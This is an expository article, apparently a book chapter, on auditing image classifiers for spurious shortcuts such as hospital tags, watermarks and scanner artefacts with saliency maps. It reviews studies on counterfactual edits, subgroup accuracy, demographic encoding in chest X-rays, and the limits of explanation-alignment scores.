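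In one test, a classifier had to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The experimenters had added an "L" or "R" tag, like those hospitals use to mark the left or right knee, to 50% of the healthy knees in the training set but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. For each X-ray, they divided the saliency that counted in favour of the answer into seven clusters by position. A vision-language model, the "Critic", received the X-ray, the clusters, the correct label and the expert's description. It described what each cluster covered and whether that was relevant to the diagnosis. A second model, the "Judge", turned this into a yes or no for each cluster. The expert's description concerns the knee, so in principle nobody has to anticipate the tags.

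With GPT-4o in both roles, 87% of the clusters the system flagged contained part of a tag. The figure was 100% with GPT-5 and only 42% with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so judging clusters is probably no longer the main limitation. But these percentages cover only the flagged clusters, so they don't measure how many tags the system missed.

The researchers also asked 18 people with a background in data science to judge the clusters from the knee test and a similar test on skin lesions. They agreed with the system 88% of the time, but they weren't doctors, so their agreement is better evidence that the system's verdicts look reasonable than that they are medically right. In the skin test, the biasing feature was a coloured bandage, but the system rejected every cluster outside the lesion, with or without a bandage. It would also have rejected the surrounding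 skin that interested the dermatologist. An auditor can use such a system to sort thousands of maps, but a specialist should see a sample of what it rejects.

Koebler and colleagues also started with the images whose predictions were most confident, because a model that has found an easy cue tends to be very confident. In the knee data, 56% of those images contained a tag, compared with 25% of a random sample and 2% of the images with the least confident predictions. This would work less well if the model were just as confident about images it judged without relying on such a cue.

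### Changing the suspected feature

By this stage the auditor suspects a particular feature, such as snow or a source tag, but has only saliency maps and a correlation as evidence. To confirm that the feature affects the model, the auditor has to change it without changing the rest of the image.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the source tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier changed its answer to "horse". They show only a few such pictures, which is enough to prove that the tag can change the older classifier's answer but not to measure how often it does.

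Removing a feature tests whether the model needs it, and adding the feature tests whether it can produce the answer by itself. If a model answers "wolf" when a picture shows either snow or a wolf's muzzle, removing the snow from a picture of a wolf won't change the answer, so removal alone would miss the bias. Adding snow to pictures of huskies would reveal it.

The simplest edit is to cover a feature with a grey patch, but the patch is itself unusual and may disrupt the model's output. A more natural edit replaces the feature with one from another picture or randomises it. Bang and colleagues randomised the colours of the square in the digit test. For the aeroplanes, Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the type of padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

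Every edit needs a control. Suppose an auditor replaces the snow with grass in 200 wolf pictures, and the model stops answering "wolf" in 150 of them (75%). The auditor then makes an equally large change to the sky in the same pictures, and the answer changes in ten (5%). About 70 percentage points are therefore due to the snow rather than to the editing. Recording the change in the class score is also useful, because a feature can influence the score without changing the answer.

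Image generators can also propose the edits. Delzer and Bender describe methods for finding small, realistic changes to a picture that reverse a model's answer. They tried this on a smile classifier that had learned to rely on how opaque a watermark was. In one portrait, the generator changed the mouth into a smile. In another, it left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder, and the classifier's answer still changed to "smiling". The auditor doesn't have to name the watermark beforehand, because the change is visible in the edited picture.

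If a person then judges whether each edited picture belongs to the new class, those judgments give a score for the whole dataset. Suppose 1,000 edits reverse the model's answer, but only 300 of the people are smiling afterwards. In the other 700, something irrelevant changed the answer. The main technical difficulty is keeping the generator to realistic changes, because faint noise that means nothing to a person can also fool a classifier. The generator may also alter several things at once, and then the auditor has to test them separately.

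After any edit, the auditor should measure the model's answers, not just compute new saliency maps. Anders and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate a model to produce almost any saliency map without changing its predictions. A better-looking map is therefore weak evidence that the edit worked.

### Labelling the feature and measuring the harm

The auditor can now run a subgroup audit, which requires labels for the feature, at least in the test set. A person could label snow quickly by looking through the pictures, but finding a rare artefact in a large medical collection takes much longer.

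Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, reduce the work by using the model's own internal activations, the numbers that it computes on the way to an answer. They start with a few images that contain the artefact and a few that don't, and find the direction in which the activations of the two sets differ. Every other image gets a score:

bias score = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + …

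Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the image's activations, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the components of the direction. If the direction is (0.8, 0.6), an image with activations (2, 1) scores 2.2 and one with (0.5, 0) scores 0.4. People check the images with the highest scores first and correct the labels. The researchers then recalculate the direction from the larger set and repeat the process.

The accuracy of the ranking depends on the accuracy of the direction. Pahde and colleagues warn that models can mix valid features with irrelevant ones, for instance the colours that indicate a dangerous lesion with natural differences in skin tone. People should therefore also check a random sample of the low-scoring images, or the labels will miss cases that the model represents unusually.

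The tissue images show how much harm a subgroup audit can reveal. Delzer and Bender's model correctly classified 99.0% of the validation images, which had the same link between hospital and cancer as the training data. Its accuracy was 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, and 9.2% in the worst group.

Each group must also have enough images for a reliable accuracy estimate. The validation set had 200 images, with only two in each rare group, so the measured accuracy for those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Measuring an accuracy near 50% to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 images per group. If the collection has fewer, the auditor has to gather more or make them by editing, and edited images have the faults described above.

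The harm also depends on how common the worst group is where people will use the model. The tissue model is 9.2% accurate on that group, so for every 1,000 images, it would make about nine errors on the group if ten images belonged to it, and about 227 if 250 did. The auditor therefore needs an estimate of the group's share from the hospital that plans to use the model, since the share in the training data may be very different.

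## Biases that the score misses

A model can have a high alignment score and still be biased. The biasing feature may lie inside the marked region, or it may be a property of the whole picture, such as its brightness. The model may also use the feature in so few pictures that the average score barely changes.

### Features inside the marked region

Bang and colleagues' survey includes models that are well aligned but inaccurate. One explanation they suggest is that a model can rely on the wrong property of the right object. Their example is a model that recognises apples only by colour, because all the apples in its training data are red. Such a model would probably miss green apples, and it might label a red ball "apple". But its saliency maps would highlight the apple, which is what a person would mark.

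IoU could even favour the colour-based model. Suppose the outline of an apple contains 1,000 pixels. Almost all of them are red, so the model might have 900 salient pixels inside the outline and none outside, for an IoU of 0.9. A model that recognises apples by the stalk and the hollow around it might have only 100 salient pixels and an IoU of 0.1, even though it would also recognise green apples.

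A saliency map shows where the evidence is, but not whether the model responds to the colour, texture or shape there, so drawing the outline more carefully doesn't help.

A wider region causes fewer false alarms but more missed biases, because it contains more features of this sort. Bang and colleagues suggest that a later audit of smile classifiers could mark the whole face, which would prevent the false alarm about model B. That audit would still catch a model that relied on hair, but it would miss one that relied on skin tone.

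### Properties of the whole image

A model that relies on overall brightness can have the same alignment score as one that doesn't. For example, suppose an image has four pixels, of which only the first belongs to the object, and the model's gradients are 5, 1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1.7. With a cut-off one standard deviation above the mean, only the first pixel is salient, so IoU and the Pointing Game both give a perfect score of 1.

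Now suppose the model also responds to the image's average brightness. Every pixel contributes equally to that average, so every gradient rises by the same amount, say 10. The gradients become 15, 11, 11 and 11. The cut-off also rises by 10, so the first pixel is still the only salient one and both scores are still 1. But brightening every pixel by one unit would now raise the class score by 48 instead of 8.

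The same is true of larger images, as long as the added amount doesn't change the sign of any gradient. The energy-based Pointing Game score does change, because the object's share of the total saliency falls from 5/8 (63%) to 15/48 (31%), not far above the chance level of 25%.

Blur, image noise and the typical look of a particular scanner are harder to express in a formula, but they also affect pixels everywhere, including inside the marks. A model that identifies the scanner from the texture of the lungs could pass an audit in which the lungs are the marked region.

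Chest X-rays contain demographic information of this kind. Radiologists can't see a patient's race in an X-ray, but models can predict it. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a study that predicted race from a histogram of grey levels, which records how many pixels have each shade but not where they are.

Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose diseases and then tested how well a small classifier could predict race from the networks' internal features. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC for race was 0.639 with whole X-rays and 0.630 when they hid everything except the lungs and a margin around them. On X-rays from a different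 hospital, hiding the same areas lowered the AUC for race more, from 0.623 to 0.566, but it also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.742 to 0.696.

Cropping the X-ray to a box around the lungs lowered the AUC for predicting race at the second hospital to 0.593, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups narrowed from 0.078 to 0.068 at that hospital and widened slightly at the first, from 0.033 to 0.035. This evidence is weaker than Sutariya and Petersen's claim that cropping is an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning.

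Chest X-rays also contain information about patients' health insurance. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to distinguish patients with public insurance from those with private insurance, using X-rays with no recorded disease. The best network reached an AUC of 0.70. To locate this information, they divided the images into nine squares and retrained another network, which had an AUC of 0.668 on whole images. Its AUC was between 0.651 and 0.667 when one square was removed, and between 0.592 and 0.638 when only one square was kept. Every square therefore held some of the information, but none was necessary. Chen and colleagues don't know whether the information comes from the patients' bodies or from the way hospitals took the images.

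These experiments show that the information is available, but they don't show that a diagnostic model uses it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues trained some networks on X-rays in which sex almost perfectly predicted fluid around the lungs, and others on balanced data. For one type of network, sex was about equally easy to predict from the internal features of the biased and balanced versions (AUCs of 0.924 and 0.909), although the balanced version was much more accurate on its worst group. But MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes research in which the models that best predicted demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. Finding demographic information in a model's features is therefore a reason to test the model further, but it doesn't prove that the model is biased.

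Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues also tried to correct biased models by weakening their internal features in image regions associated with sex and strengthening them in regions associated with the task. For a classifier of hair colour in portraits, accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. For the same type of network on the X-rays, it rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%. They suspect that the cues to sex are concentrated in parts of the face but spread widely across the X-ray, for example through the shadow of breast tissue. Another possible reason is that the fluid isn't always in the same place, which makes it harder to strengthen the right regions.

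### Features that few images contain

An average can also hide a strong bias that affects only a small share of the images. Let f be the share of images that contain the biasing feature, a the Pointing Game score on images without it and b the score on images with it. The overall score is then

(1 − f) × a + f × b

Suppose 50 of 1,000 images have a watermark, and the model relies on it whenever it is present. If the score is 0% on these images and 80% on the rest, the overall score is 0.95 × 80% = 76%. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so 76% is distinguishable from 80%, but the auditor cannot know that the score would have been 80% without this bias. Scores can easily differ by more than four points between training runs.

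The harm can still be large. If another hospital puts the watermark on 60% of its images, the same model will rely on the watermark in 60% of cases there, and its score will drop to 32%.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues found groups of images that a single map for the whole dataset would have hidden. For each image, they estimated which regions supported the intended task and which matched a model trained to predict a named attribute, then grouped images with similar patterns. One of their hair-colour classifiers correctly classified about 87% of a balanced test set but misclassified nine of the ten images most typical of one group. Those ten images were mostly of men, and mostly of people with blond hair. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose to show the groups with the highest error rates. In a fairer test, they estimated each group's error rate from half of the test images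 and ranked the other half by those rates. The top 20% of the ranked images contained well over 20% of the errors.

### Training models to stay inside the mask

If alignment is a good guide to bias, making a model rely on the marked region should also make it work better on data where the spurious correlation doesn't hold. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this expectation, which they had shared when they began. They built three tasks in which an irrelevant feature predicted the label in the training data and predicted the opposite label in the test data. They then trained a standard convolutional network, ResNet-18, on each task in six ways:

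- Ordinary training, without masks.
- Masked training, which shuffles the pixels outside the mask. The test images are unaltered.
- ActDiff, which shows the network both the full image and the shuffled version, and penalises differences between its internal activations.
- Adversarial training, in which a second network tries to tell from the activations whether the image was shuffled, and the first learns to prevent this.
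- GradMask, which penalises gradients outside the mask.
- RRR, the similar penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons*.

They repeated each kind of training ten times. To measure IoU, they tried three saliency methods and kept as many salient pixels as there were pixels in the mask.

In the synthetic task, the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In the training images, the answer determined which bottom corner contained a small box, and the test images swapped the corners. The ordinary network learned to use the box and had a test AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of images the wrong way round. Networks with higher overlap generally had higher AUCs. Masked training was a partial exception, because its networks generalised well although their saliency maps still highlighted the box.

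The other two tasks used chest X-rays. In the site task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. The training data combined two X-ray collections, and 90% of the ill patients came from one of them. The mask was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differed visibly. In the view task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the training images with pneumonia were taken with the X-ray beam passing through the patient in the same direction, either front to back or back to front. Here the masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The table gives average results, with IoU based on plain gradients.

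| Training | Site task, AUC | Site task, IoU | View task, AUC | View task, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, data without the spurious correlation | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

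In both the view and site tasks, an auditor who compared only overlap scores would have chosen the wrong networks. In the view task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08. (The paper's text mentions a minor increase in overlap at one point, but its figures show a decrease with all three saliency methods.) GradMask raised overlap to 0.17, the same as for the network trained without the spurious correlation, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing. In the site task, both ActDiff and GradMask overlapped more with the mask than the network trained on unbiased data did, yet their AUCs were about 0.2 lower.

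Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image. The direction of the X-ray beam supports this, because it changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso, so even the boxes around the pneumonia contain evidence of the beam's direction. They also explain that a network can do well despite poor overlap, because a filter it learned from tissue inside the mask may respond to similar tissue outside. This lowers the overlap but does not necessarily make the answer worse.

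### The same results read as an audit

Auditors usually want to know whether an ordinary model trained on biased data scores lower than one trained on unbiased data. In these experiments, it did. In the site task, overlap was 0.40 with the spurious correlation and 0.48 without it. In the view task, overlap was 0.10 with the correlation and 0.17 without it. The other two saliency methods gave differences in the same direction.

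These differences are fairly large compared with the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.03 in the site task and 0.02 in the view task. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen biased model would score below a randomly chosen unbiased one about 97% of the time in the site task and 99% in the view task. The score therefore gave some information about the bias, but it was a poor guide to which training method had removed it.

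The comparison is weakened by the biased and unbiased models having different test sets. In the view task, the biased models' test images of pneumonia came mostly from one view, and the boxes may be a different size in that view. An audit would also normally use test images with the same spurious correlation as the training data, not the opposite one.

A score of 0.40 would be very hard to interpret without a reference model, because an unrelated map would have an IoU of about 0.33 if the circle fills half the image and about 0.43 if it fills 60%. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found an extreme case of this problem. Qiu turned saliency maps into boxes, then moved the boxes to positions that didn't depend on the map. In one of the two X-ray collections, a box in a fixed position passed the overlap test for enlarged hearts every time, because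 the heart is always in roughly the same place.

Qiu also tested a new saliency method that combines a classifier's map with one from a separate network that marks unusual tissue. On a strict test, the new method's maps overlapped more with the radiologists' boxes than the standard methods' maps did. But they were the least faithful to the classifier, judged by how its output changed when Qiu covered parts of the image. A saliency method that is good at finding disease can therefore produce a high score even when the classifier relies on something else.

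GradMask penalizes gradients outside the mask during training. Gradient-based overlap measures nearly the same thing, so a high score for a GradMask model shows mainly that the penalty worked. Bang and colleagues propose adding alignment to the training objective, which may improve some models but makes the score much less useful for testing them. An auditor should ask whether the developer trained on the masks and, if so, rely on other tests.

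Viviano and colleagues caution that their datasets were small and all medical, with very strong correlations, and that it is too early to rule out a relationship between overlap and generalisation. Their experiments also don't settle whether the relationship is stronger among models trained without masks, the kind most auditors will see. The Waterbirds experiments by Serianni and colleagues suggest that the relationship can be stronger in such models, at least when the biasing feature is a background easy to separate from the object.

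### Checks for each kind of miss

For features inside the marked region, the auditor can change one property of the object at a time without moving it. Recolouring the apples tests for reliance on colour, and scrambling small patches within the outline tests whether the model needs the shape. The auditor doesn't have to suspect redness in particular, because a short list of properties (colour, texture, shape and size) covers many possibilities. The other classes can serve as the control. If turning the photographs grey lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points for apples and 10 for the average class, colour is unusually important for apples, and the auditor then has to judge whether it should be.

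For properties of the whole image, the auditor can vary brightness, contrast, sharpness and noise by amounts that wouldn't change a person's answer, and count how often the model's answer changes. Blur belongs on this list because *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* used it as a planted bias.

Another test is to hide the marked region. If a model can still diagnose a disease without seeing the diseased area, it is using other evidence. *Mask of Truth* (2025) tested classifiers on chest X-rays and eye photographs with different parts hidden, and found a possible spurious correlation in one collection of eye photographs.

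*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) adds a control. The experimenters blacked out the radiologist's box in 452 X-rays, then blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, for example at the matching spot on the other side of the chest. A model that identifies the scanner would probably change few answers in either case, and an auditor should treat that as a warning even if the model's alignment score is high.

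To catch features that appear in only a few images, the auditor should report the spread of the scores as well as the average, and break the scores down by class and, where records allow, by hospital or camera. The auditor should again examine the sufficient context group first, because a rare feature is easier to notice there.

Some biased decisions will have normal scores, so it's also worth looking at a random sample. A sample of about 150 images has a 95% chance of including at least one with a feature that occurs in 2% of the set. Recognising the feature as a pattern takes several examples, so a sample of 300 or 400 is more realistic.

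## Whether saliency maps can expose an unsuspected bias

An audit assumes that saliency maps are accurate, meaning that the model uses the bright areas and largely ignores the dark ones. The misses described so far can happen even with accurate maps. If the maps are inaccurate, an auditor could also overlook a tag in plain view, or conclude that the model relies on a tag it ignores.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

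In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can expose an unsuspected bias. They trained models to judge a child's stage of growth from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify ten dog breeds from photographs. They gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a pair of striped vertical bars or a blurred background.

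Before computing any saliency maps, the researchers tested each model by adding the signal to images it had not put in the marked class and counting how often its answer switched to that class. They called a model biased if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

They computed maps with four methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation (which discards negative values on the way back through the network). They didn't test Grad-CAM. To compare maps, they used structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, on which identical pictures score 1. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They had three main measures:

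- **Known signal.** This compares a biased model's maps, on images with the signal, to an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern.** This compares the maps of a biased and a normal model on images without the signal. A high score is bad, because nothing in the maps would alert the user.
- **False alarm.** This compares the maps of a biased and a normal model on images with the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal model looks as suspicious as the biased one. A variant compares the normal model's maps to the ideal map of the signal.

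The table gives the results for the tag. The first three columns of figures show the range over plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

| Measure | Hands | Knees | Dogs | Guided Backpropagation, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
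| False alarm, against the ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

When an image contained a tag that the model relied on, the saliency maps usually marked it. They were much worse at revealing a reliance on blur. Even on blurred images, the biased models' maps scored only 0.13 to 0.35 against the ideal map.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can confirm a visible signal that the user already suspects but can't reveal an unknown one. Their cause-for-concern figures, which compare biased and normal models' maps when no tag is visible, support the second claim less than the researchers suggest. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, give or take 0.02. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the biased models' maps looked quite different from the normal models' maps even without a tag.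 Only Guided Backpropagation's score fits the conclusion well.

The low scores don't prove the opposite either. Two normal models trained from different random starting points might also produce maps with a similarity of only 0.35, in which case the score would have nothing to do with the tag. The rule of thumb is based on pairs of unrelated pictures, which score close to zero. A better baseline would be pairs of normal models, like the 12 ImageNet classifiers that Denain and Steinhardt used as their reference. Even if two maps really differed, the auditor wouldn't know from that to look for a tag.

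### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

The user study in the same paper is more direct evidence. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Participants rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend each of several dog breed classifiers for use. One group knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal and the other didn't.

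The study tested SmoothGrad maps and two other kinds of explanation. TCAV scores how strongly a model's answer depends on a concept that the user names, such as "floppy ears". Influence functions identify the training images that most affected a prediction. In the control condition, participants saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Biased model, no warning | Biased model, warning |
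|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only TCAV brought the biased model's median rating below 3, the middle of the scale, and it did so only with a warning. TCAV requires someone to name the concept.

The maps were of some use, though. Among people who had not been warned, those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the normal model a 4 and the biased one a 3, while those in the control condition gave both a 4. The maps seem to have made people hesitate, but an audit needs more than that. Influence functions lowered the rating of the normal model too, so they may have just made people more wary.

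In explanation alignment, the study applies mainly to the fourth step of an audit, when a person looks at heatmaps to work out what is wrong. Computing the score doesn't require a person to interpret heatmaps.

### When the test images don't contain the cue

The cause-for-concern measure simulates a user who has only images without the signal. An alignment audit usually has images with the signal too, because a randomly split test set contains them. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to compute maps for images that contain the signal, and for the class it is linked to. An auditor who scores every test image for its predicted class will do both without knowing what the signal is, so the known-signal row is the better guide to what an audit can detect. But if the tag appears in only one of five equally common classes, it affects about a fifth of the images, which is another reason to report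 scores by class.

The problem returns when the auditor's images come from somewhere else, such as a hospital that doesn't use the tag. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained on pictures with a planted patch. It often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was missing. Grad-CAM couldn't show why, because the test image had no patch to highlight. The paper's method revealed the patch by finding the training images that influenced a prediction and marking the pixels in them that mattered.

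A saliency map can highlight a cue's usual location even on images that lack the cue, if the cue was always in the same place during training. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely by an AI model, trained a small network to tell cats from cars after putting a white square in the top left corner of every car picture. On test images with the square, the saliency peak fell in that corner 96% of the time with plain gradients and 100% with Grad-CAM. On images without the square, it still fell there 56% and 92% of the time, respectively. This makes sense for gradients, because whitening the empty corner would change the class score a great deal. This is a single demonstration with 300 training images per class, and it provides little evidence about tags whose position varies.

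### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied to Adebayo and colleagues in the same year, first criticizing the similarity measure. They drew artificial heatmaps for a simple task with a planted stripe, marking the stripe for the biased model and the shape for the normal one. The cause-for-concern score was 0.991 for these heatmaps and 0.996 when they replaced them all with random noise. A measure that scores perfect and worthless explanations nearly the same isn't much use, and its values clearly depend on the kind of picture as well as on the bias.

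Their alternative replaces the human user with a second classifier:

1. Train 100 biased and 100 normal models on the same task, from different random starting points.
2. Compute maps from 70 models of each kind, and train a classifier to tell from a single map whether the model behind it is biased.
3. Test the classifier on new images and the other 60 models. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is no better than guessing.

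The planted signal was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image, and the maps were made with Integrated Gradients. On dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, overall accuracy was between 72% and 83%. On images without the signal, accuracy was 84% to 90% for the class linked to the signal and 59% to 69% for the other classes. On 3dshapes, a set of rendered scenes, accuracy was at least 98% in every case, even for images of the other classes without the signal.

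The maps of biased models differed from those of normal models, even on images without the signal, so "ineffective" is too strong a word for the maps themselves. But this doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown bias, because Cardozo and colleagues needed 70 models with the bias they wanted to detect to train the second classifier. They also report that people looking at the 3dshapes maps would see no obvious sign of the bias. An alignment score, which reduces each map to one number, would probably lose most of the information that separates biased from normal models. A useful follow-up would train the second classifier on squares and stripes, then test it on a kind of bias that wasn't in its training data.

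### Maps that mark a tag the model ignores

The false-alarm results apply more directly to explanation alignment because they concern images that contain the signal, as an audit's test images do. If a normal model's map highlights a tag that the model ignores, the added saliency outside the marked region lowers the score.

In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, the normal models' maps often resembled the tag nearly as much as the biased models' maps did. For dogs and plain gradients, they resembled it more (0.76 against 0.71). Some of this similarity may come from blank space. An ideal map of a small tag is almost entirely dark, so any map that is mostly dark will resemble it to some extent.

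In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) avoided that difficulty by measuring the saliency inside a watermark. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, 25 on each of three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the biased version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each, and the third version had no watermarks.

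The biased networks did use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same bias and 0.79 on balanced ones, while the balanced networks scored 0.89 on both. Clark and colleagues then gave all the networks the same test photographs, with and without the watermark, and calculated

relative importance = average saliency in the watermark's area / average saliency in the whole image

Without the watermark, this ratio was about 1. With the watermark it was about 2, whichever version the network had learned from. A watermark covering 10% of the picture would therefore get about 20% of the saliency, even from a network that could never use it as a clue. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the saliency method, while whether the network had learned from the biased or the balanced version explained only 2% or 3%.

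Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. An edge-detection filter, which involves no model, gave a similar pattern, and so to some extent did raw pixel brightness. When they reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, Integrated Gradients and two of the other four methods mostly gave the watermark less saliency, although the picture looked the same to a person. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and a baseline, usually zero, so a pixel with a high value gets a high score even if its gradient is ordinary.

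They found much the same with brightness. In photographs of animals and vehicles, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles, and a network trained on these images dropped from an AUC of 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced ones. Yet four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in bright pictures and less in dark ones, even for networks that had not been trained on the altered images. The fifth, Deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backpropagation, reacted to the brightness changes only in the biased networks, but it did no better than the others on the watermark.

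These are the most worrying results for explanation alignment so far, but they may not apply in every case. Clark and colleagues tested neither plain gradients nor Grad-CAM, the two methods Bang and colleagues used. In Bang and colleagues' digit test, the reference model's gradient peak never fell on the coloured square. Birchfield's unbiased network never had its peak on the white square with either method, even though the square was new to it. Both tests checked only the peak, however, and a watermark can double its share of the saliency without containing the peak. Hinns and Martens' planted watermark also rose in their rankings as more training images contained it, which is hard to explain by conspicuousness alone.

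The bias was also fairly mild. Only 20% of the cats had a watermark, so the networks still had to learn a lot about cats and dogs. Bang and colleagues' hair-colour ratio, by contrast, was 100 to 1. A stronger bias might well have explained more than 3% of the variation.

One result undermines the earlier suggestion to compare the audited model with models trained on data from another source. All five methods assigned the watermark more saliency in networks trained without watermarks than in the biased networks. If a pneumonia detector relies on one hospital's metal tokens, those tokens might get even more saliency in a model trained on another hospital's data, where they are unfamiliar, and the biased detector would look better. A balanced baseline like the one Achara and colleagues use would be safer, but building one requires naming the tokens in advance.

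### Background that helps without predicting the label

Saliency can also fall outside the marked region because the model uses the background to correct another feature. Statisticians call a background feature used this way a suppressor variable. It has no link with the label by itself, but it improves the prediction when combined with the other feature.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a dog's coat is pale or dark, and the photographs vary in lighting. The brightness of the coat in the picture is the coat's true paleness plus the lighting. The wall behind the dog shows only the lighting. The best model subtracts one from the other:

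(paleness + lighting) − lighting = paleness

The wall has no link with the dog's colour, but a saliency map shows the two as equally important because the gradient is 1 for the coat and −1 for the wall. If the wall reflects only half as much light, the model has to subtract it twice, which makes the wall twice as salient as the dog.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tests various explanation methods on artificial data of this kind and finds that they failed to rate the suppressor as unimportant. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives formulas for the scores in a simple two-feature problem and shows that several methods give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the two features are correlated. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods with this flaw can't establish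 that a feature and the label are linked, let alone answer questions about confounding, where a third factor links the two.

The map correctly shows that the model uses the wall. The mistake comes when an auditor concludes that the wall must predict the label. Editing the picture won't correct this mistake, because darkening the wall does change the model's answer. The auditor also has to check the data, by measuring whether walls behind pale dogs are brighter than walls behind dark ones. If they aren't, the low score doesn't come from a spurious correlation, though the model might still fail in a room with black walls.

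It is unclear how often this happens in real images. According to the 2021 paper, the effect is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, a translucent watermark could have acted as a suppressor in the balanced version, because subtracting the watermark can help a network recognize the animal. But the balanced networks gave the watermark less saliency than networks trained without watermarks did, so suppression was evidently not the main cause there.

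### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some popular saliency methods can do no better than guessing at whether a model responds to a feature. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores of all the features add up to the model's output for this image minus its average output for a baseline, such as a black image.
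- A method is linear if, whenever the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

Now suppose an auditor looks at a feature's score and has to say whether small changes to that feature would alter the model's output. The auditor's sensitivity is the probability of correctly saying "it responds", for whichever responsive model gives the lowest probability. Specificity is the probability of correctly saying "it doesn't respond", again for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

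specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing achieves this limit. An auditor who tosses a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and one who always says "it responds" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. If an auditor's rule catches every responsive model at least 90% of the time, it must clear some unresponsive models at most 10% of the time, or at a rate arbitrarily close to 10%.

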